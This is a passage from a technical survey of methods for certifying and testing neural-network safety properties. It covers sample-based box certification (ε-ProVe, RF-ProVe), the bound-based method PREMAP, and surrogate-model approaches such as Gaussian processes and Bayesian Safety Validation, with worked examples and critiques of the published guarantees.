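Uniform sampling is another way to certify a box, besides bound propagation. If many inputs drawn uniformly at random from the box are all safe, then most of the box is probably safe. A simple formula relates the number of samples to the fraction of the box guaranteed to be safe and the confidence in that guarantee. This guarantee is weaker than CROWN's, but it doesn't require the network's weights or any bounds. Because the samples must be uniform, samples concentrated near the safety boundary can't replace them.

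### How many safe samples certify a box

Suppose that a share $p$ of a box's volume is safe. A uniform sample from the box is then safe with probability $p$, and $n$ independent samples are all safe with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is below some required share $R$, this probability is below $R^n$. A box with too little safe volume therefore passes with a probability of less than $\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

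If all $n$ samples are safe, we can say with confidence $1 - \delta$ that at least a fraction $R$ of the box is safe. For $\delta = 0.001$ and $R = 0.995$, this takes 1,379 samples.

Marzari and colleagues take the rule from a 1942 theorem by Wilks about the smallest of $n$ sampled values. The theorem implies, with confidence $1 - R^n$, that at least a share $R$ of the box has a margin no lower than the smallest sampled margin. If that smallest margin is zero or more, at least a share $R$ of the box is safe, with the same confidence.

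The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of inputs, the size of the network or its activation functions. A box with 2,000 inputs needs the same 1,379 samples as a box with two. This is the best argument for uniform sampling, since bound propagation gets looser as networks get deeper.

Confidence is cheap because $n$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Reducing the permitted unsafe share is expensive:

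| Unsafe share permitted | Samples for one box | Samples per box for 136 boxes at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 688 | 1,177 |
| 0.5% | 1,379 | 2,359 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 11,815 |
| 0.01% | 69,075 | 118,199 |

Both columns are for a confidence of 99.9%. In the last column, that confidence applies to all 136 boxes together.

### What the test can miss

In the running example, the boundary cuts off the upper right corner of the box with $x_1$ in [0, 0.45] and $x_2$ in [0, 1]. This corner is a triangle of area 0.0004, about 0.09% of the box. With probability 0.29, all 1,379 uniform samples miss the triangle, in which case the test accepts the box. Accepting it is correct under the test's criterion, which permits up to 0.5% unsafe volume. Interval bounds put the lowest margin in the box at −0.02, so a sound method would leave it undecided.

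Whether 0.5% is acceptable depends on how rare unsafe behaviour is. On ACAS Xu network 1-6, the probability of violating property P2 is at most about 0.00001 under the normal distribution in the ProbStar experiments. If the samples come from that distribution, the rule applies to probability instead of volume. The whole input region then passes as a single box about 99% of the time, even though the network does violate the property.

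### ε-ProVe

Marzari and colleagues turned the test into an enumeration method called ε-ProVe. It draws 3,500 uniform samples from a box and records the smallest and largest margin. It classifies the box as safe if the smallest margin is zero or more, and as unsafe if the largest is negative. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the process on the parts, up to 18 splits.

ε-ProVe is ordinary branch and bound with a sampled range in place of guaranteed bounds. Guaranteed bounds are at least as wide as the true range, so sound verifiers leave some safe boxes undecided. ε-ProVe accepts some slightly unsafe boxes because its sampled range is at most as wide as the true one.

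The paper also uses the samples to choose where to cut. Its preferred rule, out of five, cuts the input at the position that best separates safe from unsafe samples, choosing both the input and the position on that basis. On ACAS Xu network 2-1, this rule produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. Picking the input at random and cutting at the median of the safe samples produced 22,853 boxes in over four minutes. Cutting the longest side at the mean of the safe samples took 39 seconds, longer than the preferred rule, but produced only 1,613 boxes.

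An exact counting tool checked the 252 safe boxes that ε-ProVe returned for a small network with two inputs. Only two contained any unsafe inputs, and in both the unsafe share was below 0.05%, a tenth of what the guarantee permits.

Sampling isn't always faster than sound bounds. The ε-ProVe results include three ACAS Xu networks on which Boetius and colleagues ran their sound branch-and-bound solver for the same property, and the unsafe shares are almost identical. On network 4-9, the boxes from ε-ProVe missed 0.23 percentage points of the safe inputs after 4 seconds, while the solver took about an hour to narrow the gap between its bounds to 0.21 points. On network 5-8, ε-ProVe missed 2.6 points after 28 seconds, and the solver's gap was 1.55 points after a minute. The computers differed, and counting undecided unsafe inputs in the solver's gap makes ε-ProVe look better by comparison.

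### RF-ProVe

ε-ProVe often returns thousands of small boxes, because it builds a single tree of splits and keeps cutting along the boundary. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, replace the single tree with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each train on a different random resample of the data. Their method, RF-ProVe, works as follows:

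1. Draw 20,000 uniform samples from the input region and label each one as safe or unsafe.
2. Train many trees of depth 5 on the labels.
3. Take the leaves that contain only safe training samples as candidate boxes.
4. Draw 1,379 new uniform samples inside each candidate and keep the box only if all of them are safe.
5. Stop when the boxes cover a chosen share of the safe inputs, according to a further set of samples.

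Step 4 is necessary because a leaf may look pure only because it has few training samples. A leaf that is 2% unsafe and contains 50 samples has a 36% chance of looking pure. An ablation compared the method with and without this step on networks for three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and steering an aircraft back into formation with another (Dubins rejoin). The "safe" inputs here are those for which the network chooses a particular action.

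| Task | Without resampling: boxes | Unsafe share | Seconds | With resampling: boxes | Unsafe share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 19 | 0.39% | 2.6 | 22 | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 190 | 3.54% | 20 | 42 | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | 308 | 3.43% | 39 | 136 | 0.3% | 66 |

Resampling roughly triples the time on Lunar Lander but reduces the unsafe share by a factor of twelve. It also produces far fewer boxes for almost the same coverage, probably because it rejects many small leaves. On Cart Pole, the leaves met the 0.5% limit without resampling.

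### PREMAP and the Dubins rejoin comparison

The sound method in this comparison is PREMAP (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which builds on CROWN. For each box, it computes a linear lower bound on each inequality of the property. Inputs where all these bounds are zero or more are guaranteed to be safe, and they form a polytope inside the box. PREMAP can therefore certify part of a box even if the whole box isn't safe.

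In the running example, the lower bound over the full square is $0.73 - x_1 - 0.3\,x_2$. It certifies the inputs to the left of a sloping line, which cover 0.58 of the 0.64 safe area. Halving the square at $x_2 = 0.5$ tightens the bounds and raises the certified area to 0.63, so two polytopes cover 98% of the safe inputs. Covering as much with boxes would take many small ones along the slope.

PREMAP also uses uniform samples, but only to make choices. The samples help it estimate which box has the most uncertified safe volume and decide which input to split and which slopes to use for the CROWN lines. As in the tree method, a misleading sample can't make an unsafe region count as safe.

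Zhang and colleagues describe their quantitative guarantees as exact, but their algorithm estimates the volume of the polytopes by sampling. Every certified input is still safe, but the reported coverage, such as "the polytopes cover 79% of the safe inputs", is a statistical estimate. The tree method of Li and colleagues avoids this problem because the probability of a box is easy to compute.

Marzari and colleagues ran all three methods on Dubins rejoin with a coverage target of 90%:

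| Method | Regions | Coverage | Unsafe share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-ProVe | 136 boxes | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 boxes | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 |
| PREMAP | 1,002 polytopes | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |

RF-ProVe is ten times as fast as PREMAP and covers more with far fewer regions. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before reaching the target.

PREMAP probably missed the 90% target mainly because its run was cut short. Each iteration splits one region into two, which adds one to the count. Zhang and colleagues capped their own experiments at 1,000 iterations, so a count of 1,002 suggests that the same cap stopped this run. In their test on the same input range, PREMAP reached a 75% target with 677 polytopes in 590 seconds. A run without the cap would show how long it takes to reach 90%.

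The advantage is also much smaller on Lunar Lander, where PREMAP took 85 seconds and RF-ProVe took 59 for about the same coverage. Many users would accept the extra 26 seconds for a guarantee without exceptions.

### Why samples near the boundary can't certify a box

Like the tree method of Li and colleagues, RF-ProVe proposes and certifies boxes in separate steps, but it certifies them with fresh uniform samples instead of CROWN. The samples used for proposals can again be drawn in any way, but those in the statistical test must be uniform over the box, because otherwise the share of safe samples would not reliably estimate the share of safe volume.

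A steeper version of the earlier one-input example shows how badly this can go wrong. The margin again rises slowly from zero at $x = 0.2$ to 0.05 at $x = 0.7$, but then falls with a slope of −200 and reaches zero at $x = 0.70025$. Everything beyond that point is unsafe, which makes 37% of the box [0.2, 1] unsafe. Ten uniform samples from the box have a 99% chance of including an unsafe one.

Now suppose the test uses only inputs whose margin is between −0.01 and 0.01. Inside the box, these inputs form a safe stretch of length 0.1 next to the gentle crossing and a half-unsafe stretch of length 0.0001 around the steep one. Only about one sample in 2,000 is unsafe, so the probability that all 1,379 samples are safe is 0.50. Half the time, the test would report that at least 99.5% of the box is safe when the true figure is 63%.

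If the sampling density is known and positive everywhere in the box, weights can correct for uneven sampling. Discarding every input outside a narrow band around the boundary makes this correction impossible, because the rest of the box then has no samples to weight.

Boundary samples can still reject a box, since one unsafe input is enough. An algorithm could first search for an unsafe input near the boundary, then run the uniform test only on the boxes where it finds none. The guarantee would still hold, because the extra search can only remove boxes.

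The box must also be fixed before the algorithm draws the test samples. RF-ProVe doesn't quite follow this rule, because it accepts a leaf without drawing new samples if the leaf already contains 1,379 training samples. The tree placed the leaf's sides to keep unsafe training samples out, so the samples inside are not an independent test. The effect is probably small for large leaves of shallow trees, and always drawing new samples would remove it.

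Marzari and colleagues trained their forests only on uniform samples. Adding samples near the boundary might help the forests place the sides of the boxes more precisely, so that each box covers more and fewer candidates fail. Any substantial gain would have to come from the larger boxes, because failed candidates already take little time to reject. An algorithm that stops at the first unsafe sample needs only about 28 draws on average to reject a box that is 3.5% unsafe.

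### Does the confidence hold for all boxes at once?

The RF-ProVe paper defines its task as finding a set of boxes that, with confidence $1 - \delta$, has at most a small unsafe share overall. Its test provides that confidence for each box separately, but the proof applies it to the whole set without correcting for the number of boxes. With 136 boxes and 99.9% confidence in each, the chance that all the guarantees hold could be as low as about 87%.

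Dividing $\delta$ by the number of boxes $m$ solves the problem:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/m)}{\ln R}.$$

For 136 boxes, this correction raises the number of samples per box from 1,379 to 2,359. The paper does not make this correction. It estimates that 1,024 boxes need fewer than 1.5 million samples in total, which is consistent with 1,379 per box. With the correction, the total would be about 2.8 million.

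Strictly, $m$ should be the number of candidates tested, not the number accepted. The test limits how often a bad box passes, so more bad boxes will be accepted if more are proposed. If a forest proposed a thousand boxes that were each just over 0.5% unsafe, about one would pass on average. The largest forests that the paper considers could propose 32,000 boxes, which would require 3,448 samples each, only 2.5 times the uncorrected number.

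The earlier paper on ε-ProVe does include a correction for multiple tests. The correction in its theorem covers only the boxes the method returns, not the others it tests, but this makes little difference in practice because 3,500 samples are enough for over 40,000 tests at 99.9% confidence.

Another problem with RF-ProVe is that its proof adds up the volumes of boxes from different trees as if they never overlapped, though they can. Consider two boxes of height 1, one with $x_1$ in [0, 1] and the other with $x_1$ in [0.01, 1.01]. Suppose the only unsafe inputs are a strip of width 0.005 at the far left and another at the far right. Each box is 0.5% unsafe, but together they have an area of 1.01 and an unsafe area of 0.01, which is 0.99%. In general, the permitted unsafe share has to be multiplied by the sum of the boxes' volumes divided by the volume they jointly cover. The paper doesn't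 report this ratio.

A single test of the finished set would deal with both problems. For example, one could draw 20,000 new uniform samples from the union of the boxes. If 60 of them were unsafe, matching the 0.3% reported for Dubins rejoin, the unsafe share of the whole set would be below about 0.44% with 99.9% confidence. So the 0.5% claim may well be true, even though the proof doesn't establish it.

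The paper also has a theorem on coverage, but its experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires more than $n/\xi^N$ training samples for $N$ inputs, where $\xi = 2^{-D}$ for trees of depth $D$. With $n = 1{,}379$ and $D = 5$, even a single input requires over 44,000 samples, and the experiments used 20,000. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the 90% coverage measured on Dubins rejoin. This measurement may also be slightly too high, because the algorithm stops as soon as its estimate passes the target.

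### Later work

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP designed mainly for networks with many inputs. It splits on neurons instead of inputs, chooses them by how much looseness they add to the bounds, and draws new samples when a region has too few left. On traffic-sign images with a small patch that an attacker can change, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 85% of cases for a fully connected network, compared with 50% for PREMAP.

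PREMAP2 has not overtaken RF-ProVe on Dubins rejoin. After ten minutes on a third of the input range used in the comparison above, PREMAP2 covered 46.5% of the target set and the original PREMAP covered none of it, when both had to split on neurons. The original had reached 75% on the same range in about three minutes with input splits, which Björklund and colleagues note may suit this task better. The RF-ProVe paper cites PREMAP2 but doesn't include a comparison with it.

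PREMAP2 also adds confidence intervals for the sampled volumes by resampling its samples many times and recording how much the estimates vary. With 2,000 samples per region, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines Wilks's rule with bound propagation. It estimates each neuron's range from uniform samples and uses these narrower ranges to place the lines that enclose each ReLU. The resulting bounds are tighter than guaranteed ones, but they hold, with a chosen confidence, for at least a share $R$ of the box rather than all of it, so a "safe" verdict based on them is not sound.

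*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to mark the states from which a controller will stay safe indefinitely. The paper uses a forest in the style of RF-ProVe only to propose regions where this network may be wrong. The training algorithm draws states from those regions, checks each one exactly and trains on the real errors. When the search finds no more errors, an exact solver decides whether the marked region is correct.

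An impure box does little harm in this design, because the exact check discards the states that aren't errors. The forest replaces a gradient-based search that explores only a small neighbourhood around each starting point. Clement and colleagues report shorter certification times and generally larger certified regions than with that search. They attribute these gains to examples spread across the whole set of errors, which give the network more information about the set's shape than isolated points do.

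## Surrogate models for systems that are costly to test

ACAS Xu networks take so little computation that a verifier can evaluate them thousands of times per box. Testing is much slower when the network is part of a larger system, such as an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. Each evaluation then requires a simulator run, and bounding the network alone isn't enough, because the outcome also depends on the simulator's graphics and physics. In *Sequential design of computer experiments*, Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010) calculate that plain random testing takes about 50,000 runs to estimate a failure probability of 0.002 with a relative standard error of 10%. At one minute per run, that is 35 days.

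A surrogate model can reduce the number of test runs needed to a few dozen or a few hundred. It uses the runs so far to predict the margin at untested inputs and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The tester uses both the predictions and their uncertainties to choose the next run.

### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown margin as a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A covariance function $k(x, x')$ specifies how closely the margins at two inputs are related, and the relation normally weakens with distance. If the margin is zero on average before any runs, and the runs so far have returned the values $y$, the prediction at a new input $x$ has the mean and variance

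$$m(x) = k_x^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x.$$

Here $K$ contains the covariances among the tested inputs, and $k_x$ those between $x$ and the tested inputs.

Suppose that before a single run, the margin has a standard deviation of 0.4, and its values at $x$ and at the input to be tested have a correlation of 0.8. If the run returns a margin of 0.18, the prediction at $x$ is $0.8 \times 0.18 = 0.144$, with a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.24$. For a fixed covariance function, the uncertainty at $x$ depends only on which inputs were tested, not on the margins returned.

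The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. In *High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network*, Ha, Gupta and colleagues (2020) also argue that the common covariance functions are too limited for problems with many inputs. They use a neural network as the surrogate and compute several predictions for each input, each with a different random set of neurons switched off. For the next run, they choose the input where these predictions disagree most about whether the output is above the threshold.

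### Which input to test next

Suppose a Gaussian process makes these predictions for three untested inputs:

| Input | Predicted margin $m$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Chance that the sign is wrong | $1.96\sigma - \lvert m\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.019 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.194 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.001 | −0.208 |

B is the sensible choice because it may well be close to the boundary and its margin is still uncertain. Picking the candidate whose margin has the most doubtful sign would select A, but we already know that margin to within about 0.02, so we would learn little from the run. Picking the one with the largest uncertainty would select C, which is almost certainly safe.

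The last column is the straddle score, which Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*. The next run goes to the candidate with the highest score. A negative score means that the 95% interval for the margin doesn't include zero. (*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces the factor 1.96 with a random one, the square root of a draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.)

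The straddle rule is designed to locate the boundary and does not account for how likely each input is in operation. Two inputs with the same $m$ and $\sigma$ get the same score even if one is a thousand times as likely as the other. Bryan and colleagues note that the rule also tends to place too many runs at the edges of the input region. Uncertainty is high there because an edge point has neighbours on only one side, but for the same reason a run there reduces uncertainty at fewer other inputs.

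Stepwise uncertainty reduction, which Bect and colleagues developed, aims at the failure probability instead. Let $\tau_n(y)$ be the chance, after $n$ runs, that the predicted sign at input $y$ is wrong:

$$\tau_n(y) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m_n(y)|}{\sigma_n(y)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging $\tau_n$ over the distribution $P$ of the inputs gives the expected probability of misclassified inputs. The next run goes to the input $x$ that minimizes what is expected to remain of this quantity afterwards:

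$$J_n(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int \tau_{n+1}(y)\, dP(y)\ \Big|\ \text{next run at } x\right].$$

To compute $J_n(x)$, the algorithm considers 12 possible results of a run at $x$, updates the Gaussian process for each, and averages the remaining error over the 12 cases. $J_n(x)$ thus accounts for how likely the inputs are and how much a run at $x$ would reveal about other inputs. The algorithm estimates the failure probability by averaging, over $P$, the predicted chance that the margin is negative.

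The drawback is the amount of computation. Bect and colleagues limit it by considering only the inputs whose signs are most uncertain, for example 500 out of 30,000. Each new run still requires about three million predictions ($500 \times 500 \times 12$), which makes sense only if a run is slow.

### How many runs the rules save

Bryan and colleagues counted the evaluations that each rule needed before the surrogate classified 99% of test points correctly, or 95% for the function with four inputs:

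| Rule | Two inputs, smooth | Two inputs, discontinuous | Four inputs, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Largest uncertainty | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Most doubtful sign | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

The straddle rule needs between a fifth and an eighth as many evaluations as random selection. Much of this gain comes from spreading the evaluations evenly, which the largest-uncertainty rule also does, without regard to the boundary. That rule needs about 2 times as many evaluations as the straddle rule on the smooth functions and 4.5 times as many on the discontinuous one. Choosing only the point whose sign is most doubtful works badly here, because it keeps returning to the first stretch of boundary it finds.

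Bect and colleagues measured the error in the failure probability instead. Their test case is a standard problem from structural engineering with two normally distributed inputs, a failure probability of about 0.4% and a boundary made of four pieces. Every rule started from the same 10 spread-out runs. The table shows how many further runs it took, on average over 100 repetitions, until the relative error stayed below each level:

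| Rule | 10% error | 3% error | 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise uncertainty reduction | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| Most doubtful sign | 21 | 29 | 36 |
| Reduce uncertainty in a wide band around the boundary | 22 | 52 | 80 |

(The last rule behaves almost like even spreading. In 17% of its repetitions, it had not reached the 1% level after 200 runs.)

Focusing on the boundary roughly halves the number of runs needed for high accuracy, as in the first comparison. The elaborate lookahead needs only about three fewer runs than the simple rule at first, and no fewer at the end. The most-doubtful-sign rule works much better here than in Bryan and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the initial runs found all four pieces of the boundary.

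These errors understate how far the estimates may be from the true failure probability. Bect and colleagues measure them against the failure rate in a fixed sample of 30,000 random inputs, and that rate has a standard error of about 9%. So 46 runs reproduce the answer from 30,000 runs to within 1%, but they don't determine the true failure probability that precisely.

### Systems that switch abruptly

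A Gaussian process with a smooth covariance function is a poor model of a system that switches abruptly, such as a vehicle that either brakes in time or doesn't. If the measured margin jumps from 1 to −1, there is a boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, but no input has a margin of zero.

In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) therefore fit a support vector machine to the labels alone. This classifier has a smooth decision function $f$, and the estimated boundary is where $f = 0$. Their algorithm generates candidate inputs by simulating a particle moving through a landscape whose height is proportional to $f^2$. The estimated boundary is the bottom of a valley in this landscape, so the particle travels along it. None of this requires running the real simulator. The algorithm then selects a batch of candidates that are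 far from each other and from earlier runs.

The selection step is meant to spread the runs along the boundary, since rules that pick only the inputs closest to it tend to bunch the runs on one stretch. Betti and colleagues report that their method often needs fewer runs than other active-learning rules for classifiers, with larger gains for strongly curved boundaries and for problems with more inputs.

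Ha and colleagues point out that when failures are rare, nearly all the training data may belong to one class, so a classifier trained only on labels learns little about the other. They therefore prefer to predict the numerical output, but this isn't possible for systems that output only success or failure.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed for systems that are costly to test. Each run of the system returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which can return any number, but a failure probability must lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore replaces 0 and 1 with $\epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$ and fits the Gaussian process to the logarithm of the odds. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, a failure becomes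 $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$ and a success becomes −4.6, up to a scaling factor. A logistic function converts the predictions back into a failure probability $\hat f(x)$, and the estimated boundary is where $\hat f(x) = 0.5$.

Each iteration selects three new inputs, one by each of the following rules. Here $p(x)$ is the density of inputs in operation, $\hat\sigma(x)$ is the surrogate's uncertainty, $t$ is the iteration number and $\alpha$ is a constant.

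- Exploration picks the input with the largest $\hat\sigma(x)\, p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$.
- Boundary refinement picks the input with the largest $\left[\hat f(x)(1 - \hat f(x)) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)\right] p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}$.
- Failure sampling draws an input at random from $p$, restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure after an allowance for its uncertainty.

The product $\hat f(1 - \hat f)$ is the slope of the logistic function. It peaks at 0.25 on the estimated boundary and falls to 0.09 where the predicted failure probability is 0.1 or 0.9.

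The exponent $1/(\alpha t)$ makes the first two rules start with likely inputs and gradually move to less likely ones. With $\alpha = 1$, an input a thousand times less likely than another has its score divided by 1,000 in the first iteration, but only by about 2 in the tenth.

After the last iteration, the method uses the surrogate to classify every point of a $500 \times 500$ grid. It then weights the points by $p$ and estimates the failure probability as the total weight of the predicted failures.

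### Comparisons with other sampling methods

Moss and colleagues compared their method, Bayesian Safety Validation, with others on three artificial problems with two inputs and a known failure probability. Plain random sampling and population Monte Carlo, which adapts its sampling distribution as it runs, were each allowed 252,500 evaluations. Bayesian Safety Validation reached a smaller error with fewer than 1,000. On one of the problems, random sampling produced no estimate within its limit.

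A second comparison kept the surrogate and changed only how the method chose its inputs. These are the relative errors in the failure probability after 999 evaluations:

| Failure region | Uniform | Latin hypercube | Sobol sequence | Grid | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large region | 26% | 45% | 51% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Two squares | 17% | 24% | 27% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three smooth regions | 4.9% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

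(Latin hypercubes and Sobol sequences are ways of spreading points more evenly than random draws do.)

With uniform samples, the surrogate still classified about 99% of the input region correctly on all three problems. But on the first problem, its estimate of the failure probability was off by 26%, because its few mistakes were in places with high probability under $p$.

The table doesn't show that the boundary rule caused the improvement, because all three rules use $p$ and the four alternatives ignore it. Part of the gain must come from testing likely inputs. A fair control would fit the same surrogate to samples drawn from $p$, or from a mixture of $p$ and a uniform distribution.

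The ablation gives some information on the boundary rule itself. It used the two-squares problem and 90 evaluations, divided equally among the active rules, and averaged the errors over five runs:

| Active rules | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 22% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 18% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 10% |
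| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 25% |
| All three | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone is by far the worst option. Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration it concentrates on a single failure region, and this problem has two. Adding boundary refinement to exploration increases the error from 4.4% to 18%, presumably because exploration then gets only half of the evaluations. Boundary refinement helps only when combined with both other rules, where it reduces the error from 10% to 3.6%.

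The full method is only 0.8 percentage points better than exploration alone, and the paper doesn't report how much the five runs varied, so the difference could easily be chance. With 90 evaluations, finding both squares seems to matter most. Boundary refinement may help more with a larger budget, once all the failure regions have been found, but the ablation didn't test this.

### A runway detector in a flight simulator

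Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a real perception system, a convolutional neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. Searching over individual pixels would be impractical, so they searched over two parameters of the landing approach, the glide slope (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The flight simulator X-Plane generated an image for each pair of values, and a run counted as a failure if the network didn't detect the runway.

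The distribution $p$ put most approaches near a glide slope of 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and gave more weight to short distances, where detection matters most. The estimated failure probability was 0.58% after 999 runs and had settled near this value after just over 400. Of the 999 runs, 571 were failures, whereas random draws from $p$ would have produced about six.

Finding 571 failures is much more useful than finding six for engineers who want to improve the detector, especially because the failures show which combinations of slope and distance make it fail. In 2023, the developers were using the method to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

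Nobody knows how accurate the 0.58% estimate is, because the detector's true failure probability is unknown and Moss and colleagues ran the random-sampling baselines only on the artificial problems. Checking the estimate to within 10% would take about 17,000 random runs. An estimate that stops changing shows that the surrogate has settled, but the surrogate could also settle after missing a failure region.

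The estimate also depends heavily on $p$, as Moss and colleagues emphasize. If the glide slope had a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees instead of 0.5, the chance of an approach steeper than 4.5 degrees would rise from 0.13% to 0.62%. With the surrogate, the failure probability is easy to recompute for a different $p$ without new runs, although the surrogate will be less reliable for inputs that were unlikely under the original $p$.

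Some surrogate-based tests look for dangerous scenarios rather than the safety boundary. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to a measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision, and uses it to find critical driving scenarios. This is a good way to find crashes, but if the runs gather around the most dangerous scenarios, they give less information about where danger begins, and so about how much of the input region is safe.

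### Correcting for biased samples

The share of failures in a sample estimates the failure probability only if the sample comes from the operational distribution. Boundary-aware sampling concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, so about half of its samples will be unsafe almost regardless of how dangerous the system is. The 571 failures among 999 runs therefore don't mean that the detector fails 57% of the time.

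The running example shows the bias and how to correct it. Inputs are uniform on the unit square, and the true unsafe probability is 0.36. Call the inputs with a margin between −0.1 and 0.1 the band. It has an area of 0.2, and half of it is unsafe. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 samples come from the band and 100 from each of the areas on either side:

| Area | Probability | Share of samples | Weight | Unsafe samples | Weighted count |
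|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, outside the band | 0.54 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Band | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 |
| Unsafe, outside the band | 0.26 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 100 | 260 |

The raw share of unsafe samples is $500/1{,}000 = 0.50$, and it would stay at 0.50 with a million samples. Dividing each area's probability by its share of the samples gives the weight for each sample in that area. The weighted count of unsafe samples is 360 out of 1,000, or the correct 0.36.

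This correction is called importance sampling. If the samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ come from a density $q$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, y_i.$$

It is right on average for any $q$ that is positive wherever failures can occur. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$.

The formula requires a known density $q$, but the exploration and boundary rules always pick the highest-scoring input, so they have no density. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues instead sample inputs with probabilities that rise with the score, and apply the weights to the real results. They tested this on a simulated agent that must work out its position from noisy observations. In the rare-failure case, 9% of the chosen runs failed, compared with 0.041% of ordinary runs.

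For the runway detector, the weights apply to the surrogate's predictions on the grid. This removes the sampling bias, because the 571 failures no longer count directly. But weighting can't correct the surrogate's mistakes. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a region is safe, that region adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight.

### When the weights become unstable

Weights become very large where $p$ is high and $q$ is low, and boundary-aware sampling creates such regions by design. Suppose only one of the 1,000 samples comes from the safe area outside the band. Its weight is $0.54/0.001 = 540$. Then add an unsafe pocket to this area that covers 1% of the square, which makes the true unsafe probability 0.37. The single sample misses the pocket 98% of the time, and the estimate is about 0.36. The other 2% of the time, the sample adds 0.54 and the estimate rises to 0.90. The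 average over many repetitions is still correct, but a tester who runs the procedure once gets an estimate that either leaves out the pocket or is far too high.

A small effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ are the weights, is a standard warning sign. The effective sample size is about 275 for the samples in the table and 3.4 when the safe area has a single sample.

If the safe area has no samples at all, no large weight appears as a warning, and the ordinary formula leaves out the pocket completely. The variant that divides by the sum of the weights is even less accurate. Its total weight covers only the remaining 46% of the square, so it returns $0.36/0.46 \approx 0.78$.

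The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs are independent, the weight is the product of one factor per input. If each factor is 2, a sample with 20 inputs has a weight of about a million.

A simple remedy is to draw half of the samples from $p$. Then $q$ is at least half of $p$ everywhere, so no weight can exceed 2. But half of the runs are then ordinary random tests, which rarely produce a failure if the system is reasonably safe.

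### What happens if the surrogate is wrong

A Gaussian process attaches an uncertainty to every prediction, but this uncertainty depends on the assumed covariance function. Suppose two runs at inputs 0.1 apart both return a margin of 0.2, and we want to know whether the midpoint is safe. Take a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and a length scale of $\ell = 0.2$, and compare two common covariance functions for inputs a distance $r$ apart:

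| Correlation | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance that the midpoint is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$ (smooth) | 0.21 | 0.013 | below $10^{-50}$ |
| $e^{-r/\ell}$ (rough) | 0.19 | 0.15 | about 10% |

Both models fit the two results perfectly. One gives practical certainty and the other a one-in-ten risk only because they make different assumptions about smoothness, which can't be checked with two runs. If the system has a narrow unsafe pocket at the midpoint, a search using the smooth model will never look there, because the straddle score at that point is about −0.18. Moss and colleagues use the rough version, which is the more cautious choice, but its 10% also depends on an assumption.

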